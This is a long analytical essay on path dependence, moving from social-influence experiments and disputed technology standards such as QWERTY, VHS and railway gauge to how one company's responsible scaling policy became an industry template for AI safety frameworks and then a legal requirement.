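In a 2014 study, van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil also handed out early success at random, this time on four websites that people were already using. The sociologist Kieran Healy quotes the results at length in *success breeds success up to a point* (2014). On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, they took 200 new projects with no donors and gave money to a random 100. Of the projects they helped, 70 percent later attracted a donor, against 39 percent of the others. Product reviewers who received a planted "very helpful" rating went on to get more good ratings from strangers, and Wikipedia editors who received a planted award went on to get more awards. Twelve planted signatures had a weaker effect on petitions at Change.org.

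Adding more planted donors helped much less than adding the first. In a second Kickstarter test, 32 percent of projects attracted funding when the researchers planted no donor, 74 percent when they planted one, and 87 percent when they planted four, but the difference between one and four was not statistically significant. The study also did not find that planted donations helped more projects reach their funding goals. The researchers concluded that cumulative advantage might not produce runaway inequality unless competitors also differed in quality or had some structural advantage.

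Because the petition result was ambiguous, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*. They posted 400 petitions for higher taxes to reduce inequality, each starting with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. When they left out people who signed more than one petition, those that began with 5 signatures drew an average of 0.47 additional signatures, and those that began with 59 drew 0.81. The effect is real but tiny, since it takes about 150 planted signatures to produce one extra. The researchers deliberately excluded the extra publicity that a successful petition normally gets, such as a place on the site's home page. They also used the names of strangers, and signatures from friends might have persuaded more people.

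Even a single vote can have a lasting effect. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment run with a news site where users vote each other's comments up or down. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *how online ratings affect your judgment*. The researchers randomly gave some comments an up-vote and others a down-vote. Users tended to correct an undeserved down-vote. An undeserved up-vote made further positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 percent on average, according to the abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*. Taylor, one of the researchers, describes the result as path dependence in ratings in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013). If the asymmetry holds more widely, an option's unearned good reputation may be more likely to last than an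 unearned bad one.

Macy and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, applied the multiple-worlds design to American politics. Democrats and Republicans gave their opinions on unfamiliar issues, and in some worlds they could see which party had so far favoured a position more. The parties moved further apart in those worlds than among people who answered alone. But a position that Democrats favoured in one world could become the Republican position in another. Copying strengthened the division between the parties, and early participants determined which side each party took.

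### From songs to safety norms

In Music Lab, quality means popularity among people choosing alone. The equivalent for a safety norm is the share of developers that would adopt it if they could not see each other's choices. This may be a poor guide to merit, because a developer choosing alone considers its own costs and reputation, while much of the harm a norm prevents would fall on other people. Developers might therefore prefer a cheap test to an effective one. If so, van de Rijt's self-correction would bring the industry back to the cheap test. Copying could do some good, because an early lead might lead more developers to adopt a demanding norm than would if each chose alone.

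Self-correction also takes many choices, and there are few AI developers, so early accidents matter more. Suppose a fifth of developers would choose a norm if left alone, the first three happen to choose it, and each later one gives equal weight to its own preference and the choices made so far. After twelve developers, an average of 61 percent would have chosen the norm. After 1,200, the average would be 24 percent. Each Music Lab world had about 700 people, and self-correction was still under way in some when the experiment stopped.

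Safety norms are also hard to judge. A listener can form an opinion of a song in three minutes, but an outsider who sees no accident cannot tell whether a safety norm prevented one or there was never any danger. Developers that cannot judge a norm will rely more on what other companies do, which greatly slows the correction. If they give the crowd's choices and their own judgment equal weight, the gap between a norm's popularity and its underlying appeal halves each time the number of choices quadruples. If they give the crowd 90 percent of the weight, halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many choices. Van de Rijt's participants did correct themselves on difficult questions, but they only had to know what they liked to answer most of them.

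The correction speeds up again when developers can revise their choices. Suppose the twelve developers reconsider one at a time, in random order, and only their current choices count. If they still give the crowd half the weight, the gap halves after about 16 reconsiderations (fewer than one and a half per company). Even if they give the crowd 90 percent of the weight, halving the gap takes only about seven per company. These figures hold only if companies reconsider from scratch, which is rarer than revising a document.

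Expertise probably helps too, since specialists can try several options before they choose, as the participants in the third Music Lab experiment did. But early success also matters among experts. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* cites a European grant competition in which researchers who scored just above the funding line later won money at about twice the rate of those just below it. The first grant may explain some of this difference by paying for better research. In a field experiment during the 2022–2023 hiring season for economists, *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* found that publicising candidates' papers on Twitter helped the candidates, even though employers could read the papers themselves.

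The most important difference is probably that AI developers gain or lose by matching one another. Visitors to Music Lab could ignore the download counts without penalty, but a developer that departs from common practice ends up with scores that nobody can compare or faces public criticism. Van de Rijt lists both increasing returns and penalties for dissent as conditions that can produce lock-in. His evidence that copying alone seldom locks people in to a worse option therefore offers little reassurance about AI safety norms.

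Strategic companies can also resist a norm they find too burdensome, whereas visitors to Music Lab would not resist a song because it was popular. But companies can also try to create an early lead, for instance by persuading a friendly company to adopt their norm. Healy considers this kind of gaming the obvious strategy on sites like Kickstarter. The Kickstarter results suggest that the first outside endorsement would have most of the effect and that further ones would add much less.

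Finally, developers know who adopted a norm before them. Music Lab's counts were anonymous, and in the supplement to the 2006 paper Salganik and colleagues suggest that revealing people's identities could strengthen or weaken copying. On the news site, herding varied with whether users saw the opinions of friends or enemies. A safety norm associated with one company may appeal to its allies and put off its rivals. The industry could then divide into camps, as the parties did in the experiment by Macy and colleagues, with the early adopters determining which camp defends which norm.

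## Have inferior technology standards really won?

AI developers benefit from matching one another's choices, as railways, typists and computer networks do. Visitors to Music Lab did not benefit from choosing the same songs, so the history of technology standards is a better guide than song charts to whether an inferior option can keep an early lead. Economists have argued about that history since 1985, mostly over a handful of cases, and the losing option was often less impressive than popular accounts suggest.

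### The typewriter keyboard

The most famous case is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. Each key on Sholes's machine swung a metal bar up against the underside of the paper. Bars struck in quick succession tended to jam, and the typist could not see the damage without lifting the carriage. Sholes spent years rearranging the letters to reduce the jams, and the arms maker Remington put the machine on sale in the 1870s. It sold badly, and David reckons the United States had not much more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines with no typebars to jam soon appeared, and some used an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row, DHIATENSOR, had enough letters to spell over 70 percent of English words.

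Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well. David attributes this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which teachers adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices bought the machines, but typists mostly had to arrange their own training, since few employers would pay for a skill that a typist could take to another job. Offices therefore wanted the keyboard that most typists knew, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices had. Retraining typists was expensive, while manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so the manufacturers switched to the layout typists already knew.

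David called QWERTY "the wrong system" because a better layout seemed to exist. August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented it in the 1930s. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which faster typing on Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their article for general readers, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), points out that a ten-day payback would return the investment at least 23 times a year, which employers with large typing pools would hardly have turned down. Liebowitz and Margolis had great trouble finding the Navy's report and eventually got a copy from a group called Dvorak International.

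In the Navy test, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards for 83 hours and went from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent from a start of 29 words a minute. The report does not explain how the Navy chose the typists. The testers compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but averaged the QWERTY group's first four tests and its last four, because three of its members had started with net scores of zero. People improve quickly at first, so the averaging raised the QWERTY group's starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that this alone cut the group's measured gain by almost half, which would put the true gain at roughly 50 percent or more. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies during the war. According to Earle Strong, a professor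 at Pennsylvania State University, Dvorak ran the test himself.

Strong ran the main test on the other side in the 1950s for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Ten government typists trained on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

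This test has weaknesses too. Its groups of ten were too small to reveal a difference of a few percent, and Dvorak's supporters have long accused Strong of opposing the new keyboard before he tested it and of withholding his raw data. The typists also had to unlearn years of QWERTY habits, so the result helps show whether an office should have switched in 1956, but not which keyboard would have been better if everyone had learned it first. Dvorak's own studies of beginners cannot settle that question either, because the pupils they compared differed in age and ability, attended different schools and took different tests.

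Later measurements suggest a small advantage for Dvorak. In *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, Norman and Fisher (1981) simulated expert typing on a computer and found Dvorak about 5 percent faster. In *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, West (1998) had eight experienced typists type common pairs of letters on both keyboards and found Dvorak 4 percent faster. Puffert reports a later estimate by Norman of about 10 percent. With a 5 percent gain in speed, a typist who spends 100 hours relearning needs about 2,100 hours of typing to recover that time, or roughly two years at four hours per working day. A beginner has to learn some keyboard anyway, and could gain the 5 percent without extra training if other people's machines had the same layout.

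The evidence on how QWERTY won is more favourable to David. Popular histories credit a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888, which Frank McGurrin won on a Remington, supposedly as the world's only touch typist. Liebowitz and Margolis searched old newspapers and found that such contests were common. In New York a few weeks later, McGurrin typed 95.8 words a minute and May Orr typed 95.2. The following February, another typist reached 129 words a minute blindfolded on a Caligraph, which had a different keyboard. So McGurrin had rivals, and touch typing was possible without QWERTY. But Puffert notes that David's argument rested on typing schools and manuals, which taught touch typing for QWERTY first, and Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed this. They argued that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but didn't show that any did while QWERTY was taking over.

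QWERTY also began with technical merit. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, identified which letters sat on neighbouring typebars, where jams were most likely, in an 1896 Remington model, and counted how often those letters occur together in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. Such a pair would have come up about once in 860 words with QWERTY, once in 27 with Dvorak's layout and once in 14 with an alphabetical one. Kay concludes that QWERTY succeeded on technical merit, and Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, call its supposed inefficiency a misconception. The count is good evidence that Sholes solved the jamming problem. However, the supply of trained typists, rather than jam prevention, explains why companies whose machines had no typebars adopted the same layout.

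### Videocassettes

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. JVC then brought out VHS, which used a different cassette, and within a decade VHS had taken over. Arthur suggested in 1990 that luck and increasing returns had tipped the market toward VHS. He added that if Betamax was technically superior, as many people believed, the better format had lost.

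Liebowitz and Margolis found little support for that belief. Betamax and VHS used very similar technology and differed mainly in the size of the cassette. Sony wanted a paperback-sized cassette, which held an hour of recording, while JVC chose a larger one that held two hours, enough for a film. Running tape faster improves the picture but uses up the tape sooner, so a cassette with more tape can give a better picture for the same playing time. The magazine *Consumer Reports* compared picture quality four times. It preferred VHS twice and Betamax once, and found no difference the other time.

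Playing time seems to have decided the contest between VHS and Betamax. The American company RCA wanted a machine that could record a whole football game, which takes about three hours. JVC's parent company, Matsushita, had a four-hour version of VHS working six weeks later, and RCA started selling it for $1,000 in the summer of 1977. Zenith, which sold Betamax machines in America, cut its price to $996, but VHS was ahead within months. By the middle of 1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

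Increasing returns still contributed to VHS's win. Puffert cites research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so and expected a single winner. Video rental shops, which Arthur had emphasised, became important only after VHS had a strong lead, though they help to explain why Sony eventually abandoned Betamax instead of keeping it as a minority format. Researchers still disagree about whether Sony lost because of a temporary weakness. Betamax could record for five hours by the early 1980s, but by then it was too late. Liebowitz replied in 2002 that VHS's larger cassette would have been an advantage at any time.

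### Railway gauge

George Stephenson's track width of 4 feet 8½ inches spread from the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many early lines in Britain, Europe and North America. Stephenson's rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert argues that if the rivals had won, or if Stephenson had gained his experience on almost any other mining tramway, the world's railways would have developed differently.

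From the late 1830s, locomotive builders found Stephenson's gauge too cramped for more powerful engines, and many new regions chose a broader one. Better locomotive designs soon removed most of the broader gauge's advantage. By the 1860s, narrow gauges had become fashionable because narrow trains can take sharper curves and so need fewer tunnels and embankments in hilly country.

These experiments with track gauge happened mostly where there was no railway to join. Once a region had a line, a new railway with a different gauge would have had to move every through shipment between trains at the junction, which cost more than a slightly better gauge could save. A railway also couldn't change its gauge gradually, because it replaces rails and wheels at different times and each new part has to fit the old ones. Each region's first gauge therefore spread until it met another region's.

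According to Puffert, mismatches in railway gauge between regions did much more harm than choosing a narrow standard. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, and Australia and Argentina still have three each. Spain has not converted its network to match the rest of Europe because of the estimated $5 billion cost. Countries that settled on one gauge always settled on one of the earliest.

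The American South is the best-known example of a successful change. Most of its railways had a 5-foot gauge, so workers at the region's borders had to move freight between trains or change the wheels under the wagons. As trade with the North grew, the southern companies agreed to convert together. Negotiating was easier because they already belonged to an association that coordinated their freight rates. Crews prepared the track and rolling stock in advance, then moved one rail three inches inwards along more than 11,000 miles of line on 31 May and 1 June 1886. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches matched the Pennsylvania Railroad's and was close enough to the standard for trains to run through. The companies could switch because the physical change was small and there were few enough of them to agree on a date, but they adopted the gauge their neighbours already had rather than the one engineers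 thought best.

### Nuclear reactors

Most nuclear power stations have light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Canada developed reactors that use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, while Britain and France built gas-cooled reactors with graphite cores. According to Puffert's summary, the economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that light water succeeded because of the US Navy. The Navy had developed the design for submarines, where a compact reactor is a great advantage. During the Cold War, the American government wanted to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear technology quickly, so it hurried the naval design into civilian use. Engineers then gained most of their experience with light water, which made it the sensible choice for later power stations too.

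Cowan argued, with some justification, that the alternatives might have proved better with the same amount of development. A large graphite core heats up slowly if the cooling fails, which gives operators more time to react, and heavy-water reactors can run on unenriched uranium. But Britain persisted with gas cooling and built fourteen advanced gas-cooled reactors, many of them years late and far over budget, before it chose light water for its next station. Supporters of gas cooling can reply that fourteen reactors, built to several different designs, were too few to learn from. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, calls light water a suboptimal technology "if there ever was one", but offers no evidence. Nobody knows whether more development would have made one of the rivals safer or cheaper than light water.

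Cowan later modelled the general problem, as Liebowitz and Margolis describe. Each use of a technology improves it and shows how good it is, so users keep choosing the one they know. Suppose a familiar reactor is worth 10 to each of 100 buyers, while an untried one is equally likely to be worth 5 or 14. The untried reactor is worth 9.5 on average, so no buyer acting alone will choose it. But if the first buyer tried it and everyone else could see the result, that buyer would lose 0.5 on average, and the other 99 would have an even chance of gaining 4 each. A government that cared about all 100 buyers would pay for the trial. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that a failure to do so would, in principle, be remediable.

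### Internet protocols

The US Defense Department funded the research that produced TCP/IP, the rules for sending data across the internet. The department's experimental network, ARPANET, switched to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. Meanwhile, the International Organization for Standardization was drafting a more comprehensive set of rules, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), so that computers from any manufacturer could communicate. European governments supported OSI, and from 1990 the US government required federal agencies to specify it when they bought networking equipment. It dropped the requirement in 1995, by which time TCP/IP had clearly won.

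TCP/IP was already working while OSI's committees were still negotiating. The committees settled some disagreements by including several incompatible options in the standard. Universities got TCP/IP free with a popular version of the Unix operating system from 1983, and each network that joined the internet gave the next one more reason to join. It's hard to separate TCP/IP's merit from its early start, because years of use had let its developers find and fix faults that OSI's designers could only try to anticipate.

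OSI was better in at least one respect, its supply of addresses. TCP/IP allowed for about 4.3 billion, which seemed plenty for a research network, while OSI's far longer addresses allowed for many more. In 1992 the internet's architecture board proposed adopting OSI's addressing, but the engineers who wrote the internet's standards revolted and designed their own replacement. It was incompatible with the old system and spread slowly. The central pool of old addresses ran out in 2011, and operators have kept the old system going by letting many devices share one address.

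David calls this kind of repair "path-constrained melioration". People find ways to live with an inherited design, and because each patch costs less than starting again, the design never looks bad enough to abandon. His example is the millennium bug, which arose because software stored years as two digits. He expected it to cost about $300 billion to fix. He argues that economists who ask only whether a system is worth replacing today overlook what people have already spent on patching it.

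### What David and his critics disagreed about

David complained that Liebowitz and Margolis had misdescribed path dependence by likening it to chaos theory, in which tiny differences in starting conditions grow into large ones under fixed rules. His own definition requires chance. To demonstrate path dependence, he says, a historian must show that several options were available, that each would have lasted once adopted, and that whatever selected one of them had little to do with the consequences that matter now. Stephenson's early career easily passes this test, because nobody building a coal tramway was thinking about express trains. The victory of VHS mostly fails it, since buyers chose the format for its playing time.

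Another of David's critics, the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to change keyboards. David replied that she was confusing what is profitable for one company, given its history, with what would have been best for everyone. He also wanted the burden of proof to shift to anyone who believes the best option won where there are increasing returns. That's a fair point about theory, but it doesn't show that the best option lost. If neither side can prove its case, as with reactors, the question stays open.

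Liebowitz and Margolis argued in 1995 that nobody had convincingly documented a market that sustained a remediable error. David offers no such case in his later replies, and treats the demand for one as beside the point. He does find a gap in their reasons for expecting such errors to be rare, because they considered remedies through private deals but not through government. Britain's coal wagons were modernised only after nationalisation, which suggests that the omission matters.

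The two sides were often answering different questions. Puffert observes that David's remark about the wrong system takes up less than a sentence of the 1985 article, whose main claim was that history had influenced the outcome. Still, David invited the attack by reporting that retraining pays for itself in ten days, which implies a large and remediable loss. That figure did not survive scrutiny, but his claim that the order of events mattered did not depend on it.

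### Sorting the five cases

The table classifies each case by Liebowitz and Margolis's three degrees of path dependence: a harmless outcome, a regrettable but unavoidable one, and an error that somebody could have remedied. The classifications are judgements, and the one for reactors is little more than a guess.

| Winning standard | Source of its advantage | Probable loss | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
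| QWERTY | Typists already trained on it | Perhaps 4 to 10 percent of typing speed | Second |
| VHS | Longer playing time, then wide support | None shown | First at most |
| Stephenson's gauge | Earlier lines to connect with | Small from the width, larger from regional mismatches | Second |
| Light-water reactors | Naval development | Unknown | Second, possibly third |
| TCP/IP | A working network | A shortage of addresses | Mostly first, second for addresses |

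QWERTY belongs in the second degree because Sholes could not have chosen a layout that Dvorak invented about sixty years later, and because trained typists would gain too little from switching now. It would belong in the third if the Navy's results were sound. Railway builders mostly failed to foresee how much traffic would cross between regions, and the designers of TCP/IP did not expect billions of devices. Reactors are the most likely of the five to belong in the third degree, because the American government could have paid for more trials of the alternatives in the 1950s. Confirming this would require showing that the trials would probably have been worth their cost.

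None of the five is a proven third-degree case, which supports Liebowitz and Margolis's claim that such cases are scarce. But these are famous disputes, not a representative sample. The most damaging errors may also be among the hardest to prove, because technologies that lose early stay undeveloped.

The cases support a limited lesson, which is that an early lead can decide between options of similar quality, such as keyboards that differ by about 5 percent or railway gauges that differ by a few inches. A lead is less secure against a large difference that adopters can easily see. Betamax lost its head start to a machine that recorded for twice as long, which RCA could advertise. OSI's better addressing, by contrast, was of little use to a network that had all the addresses it needed in 1990. Official backing did not make up for OSI's lack of a working system, which is a warning for the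 formal standards bodies now writing rules for AI.

Safety norms resemble reactors more than video recorders in this respect, because their drawbacks are visible right away and their benefits are not. A slow or expensive norm is therefore likely to lose its lead quickly, while a convenient one that misses real dangers could keep its lead for a long time.

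## How did one company's safety policy become an industry template and a legal duty?

In September 2023 one AI company had a safety framework. By the end of 2025 twelve had one, and by July 2026 three American states had passed laws requiring large developers to publish one. It is easier to trace who copied whom here than in the history of the typewriter, which historians had to piece together from patents and old newspapers. The companies left dates and acknowledgements, and some of the laws repeat one another almost word for word. Why the idea spread is still debatable, because similar documents can appear when the idea is good, when their writers share an adviser, or when a government sets a deadline.

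### From a proposal to twelve policies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. In its announcement, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, now known as METR, for "originating and spearheading" the approach. Anthropic later credited the approach to the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that ARC Evals was part of when the policy was published.

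METR set out its own version a week after Anthropic's, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under such a policy, a developer states how dangerous a model it can handle with its present precautions, and what it will do if a model goes beyond that. METR wanted every policy to have five parts:

- limits, meaning the observations that would show it was unsafe to continue;
- protections, the precautions that contain the risk for now;
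- evaluation, the procedures for catching early warning signs;
- response, including a readiness to pause if protections fall behind;
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the company keeps its word.

METR expected the idea to appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Those who feared a catastrophe would get a promise to stop when the evidence appeared, and those who thought the danger was remote could carry on until then. METR also hoped that several developers would adopt policies within months and that outsiders would criticise and improve them. Regulators could later draw on the tested practices and hire the people who had run them. But METR had not designed the policies for lawmakers, and it expected outsiders to want higher standards than companies set for themselves.

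Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to describe their safety practices under a list of headings. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic responded to one of these headings with its commitment to pause. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) says both companies adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, though Google DeepMind took eight months.

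Days after Google DeepMind's announcement, sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable and to explain how they would stay below it. If they could not stay below it, they would not develop or deploy the model. Their deadline was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR had only three policies to compare in August 2024. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025).

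Some signatories have not kept their promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the twelve with frameworks and six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its own devices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that two prominent Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have neither signed nor published a framework.

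The total was still twelve in March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Companies have spent much of 2026 rewriting their existing frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached. METR's index lists five versions of Anthropic's policy since February.

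### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

Under most of the frameworks, a company tests its models for each dangerous ability, usually before release and sometimes during training. The company promises to tighten its security against theft and its controls on what users can do if a model reaches a capability threshold, and to hold the model back if it cannot make those changes in time.

Anthropic organised these promises into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Level 2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were not yet useful to an attacker, and Anthropic placed its own models there in 2023. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared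 with a search engine or a textbook, or that showed some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic left Level 4 undefined but promised to write the safeguards for it before any model reached Level 3.

The analogy with biosafety gave the policy a familiar structure, but it is limited because a laboratory usually knows which organism it is handling and can look up the precautions. An AI developer has to test its model to find out what it can do, and the tests may miss something. Anthropic acknowledged part of this difference when it wrote that the biosafety system was relatively stable, whereas its own would almost certainly need rapid revision.

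Other companies adopted the conditional promise but not Anthropic's numbered levels. Google DeepMind, for instance, calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". The companies' policies also cover many of the same dangers. METR found that the most common were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

Fewer policies include the later steps of the sequence than the earlier ones. Nine of the twelve give conditions for halting deployment, and all but Naver's, Cohere's, Amazon's and xAI's give conditions for halting development. Only seven promise to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, which matters because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

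The companies' approaches also differ. xAI and the coding start-up Magic put unusual weight on benchmark scores. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, concentrates on harms such as malicious code and illegal discrimination. It evidently read what other companies had written and decided against part of it. Stelling and colleagues note that Cohere explicitly leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI, on the grounds that research on the likelihood of such dangers is still immature.

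### Copying, shared advice and a common problem

Williams and Freund state that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, though they don't name the companies. Anthropic wanted others to adopt similar policies. In its 2023 announcement, the company hoped for a "race to the top", and its 2026 review lists the spread of such policies among its successes.

The wording of the thresholds offers some evidence that companies borrowed from one another. Anthropic's policy refers to people with basic technical backgrounds and gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example. OpenAI's novice has "a basic relevant technical background", and Microsoft's medium-skilled attacker has a scientific or technical education. Companies didn't have to choose this kind of person to assess the risk of biological weapons, which makes the similarity more suggestive. But G42, a technology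 company in Abu Dhabi, chose someone with only introductory experience of biology, and Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources instead. The texts also date from 2025, after several rounds of revision, so we can't tell from them who borrowed from whom.

Timing is better evidence that other companies adopted their frameworks without a record of success to go on. Anthropic first activated its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, after OpenAI, Google DeepMind and most of the later adopters had published their own frameworks. Those companies could read Anthropic's reasoning, but they could not have seen a company reach a threshold under its policy and respond as promised.

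Shared advice is another possible explanation for the similarity, besides imitation of Anthropic. METR had been consulting several parties about the idea before it published anything, and has since written example frameworks and offered to help developers write their own. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, contributed to G42's framework. As in the example of Ian and Joey on the bridge, there may be a hidden common factor, because companies that take advice from the same consultant will write similar policies even if they never read each other's.

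If METR's advice explains the resemblance, Anthropic's influence was smaller than it looks, but the outcome could still be path dependent. In 2023, METR could have promoted licensing, insurance, or a fixed list of forbidden experiments instead. It would then have helped the companies that wanted help to do that, and a different norm might have resulted.

Government pressure explains much of the timing. Companies that had signed the Seoul commitments needed a document with thresholds and halting conditions by February 2025, whatever they thought of Anthropic, and the total more than doubled that year. But three of the leading developers already had frameworks when officials wrote the commitments, so governments were partly passing on an existing idea. The pressure also had limits, since six signatories ignored the deadline without any obvious penalty.

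The policy may have spread on its merits, as a sensible answer to a problem the companies shared. Nobody can be sure in advance which abilities the next model will have, so a fixed rule would be too strict for weak models or too lax for strong ones. A conditional rule avoids both mistakes. That is a good reason to expect some agreement even if the companies had not copied one another, as Braun and Gilardi describe for problems with a natural solution.

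The same feature also made the policies attractive for a less admirable reason, which is that it let companies put off expensive safeguards. A company that expects to reach a threshold in three years pays for some tests now and for the safeguards later, if at all. In the meantime it can revise the policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. A norm that is easy to adopt and amend can spread quickly whether or not it prevents much harm.

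The companies probably copied an idea from both METR and Anthropic, and governments then came to expect companies to follow it. The idea was reasonable, but the adopters had no evidence that it would work better than the alternatives, because nobody had tried any of them.

### How much of the best content spread

If developers had been copying to learn, the strongest provisions should have spread along with the general form. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks, which allows a rough check of this.

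The researchers wrote 65 criteria under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. They adapted the criteria from established practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. One criterion is whether the company has stated the maximum risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths or a sum of economic damage. They scored each framework on each criterion, from 0 for no mention to 100 percent for an exemplary provision. Vague language such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. They weighted the criteria within each heading by importance and gave the four headings equal weight. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

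Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI second with 33, and Cohere last with 8. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, three times the median. This is the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion.

Suppose three companies are scored on three equally weighted criteria, and each scores 60 on a different criterion and 0 on the other two. Each company averages 20, so the median is 20, but the peer ceiling is 60. A large gap between the median and the ceiling means that good provisions exist but are spread across different companies' documents.

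| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, although companies could borrow methods from any bank or airline. METR found some form of accountability in all twelve policies, but Stelling and colleagues gave most companies zero on whether they have an executive in charge of risk, while Anthropic got 75 percent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Hardly any other company copied the detailed provision in the most influential framework, although doing so would have been fairly easy.

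Companies therefore adopted the form of the safety framework more widely than its strongest provisions. That pattern fits emulation better than learning, because a company can look responsible by publishing a document with the expected headings, even if it omits the provisions that would reduce risk. It also fits a simpler explanation, that each company understood the stronger provisions and judged them too costly or restrictive. Either way, the number of frameworks is a poor measure of how far good practice has spread.

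All twelve policies also share two gaps. No company committed to a process for discovering unidentified kinds of danger, and none scored as high as 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. METR's list of five parts didn't explicitly include either. Companies working independently might have differed more in what they left out, so the shared omissions may come from the common template, but these may also be the hardest parts to write.

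The scores have weaknesses. The peer ceiling takes the highest of twelve grades on each criterion, so it tends to pick up graders' mistakes in a company's favour. If all twelve frameworks deserved 25 percent on a criterion and each had a one in ten chance of wrongly getting 50, there would be a 72 percent chance of at least one such mistake, which would double the ceiling for that criterion. The reviews for consistency should have reduced this problem, but 54 percent is probably somewhat too high. SaferAI also wrote the criteria after helping with G42's framework, which came third.

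More fundamentally, the study measures only what companies wrote down. A threshold can score well and still be too high to catch a dangerous model, and a company can break its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the published evaluation results that its framework had promised. A company with sound private practices but a thin public document would score badly. The scores also don't measure how much harm a framework would prevent, so a score of 54 percent doesn't imply three times as much prevention as a score of 18 percent.

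### How the template entered the law

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Signing the Code is optional, but a company that refuses must demonstrate compliance in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

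Independent experts drafted the Code over several rounds, with comments from the companies (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). They had many existing promises to build on. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from companies' own documents that are relevant to each safety measure in the third draft.

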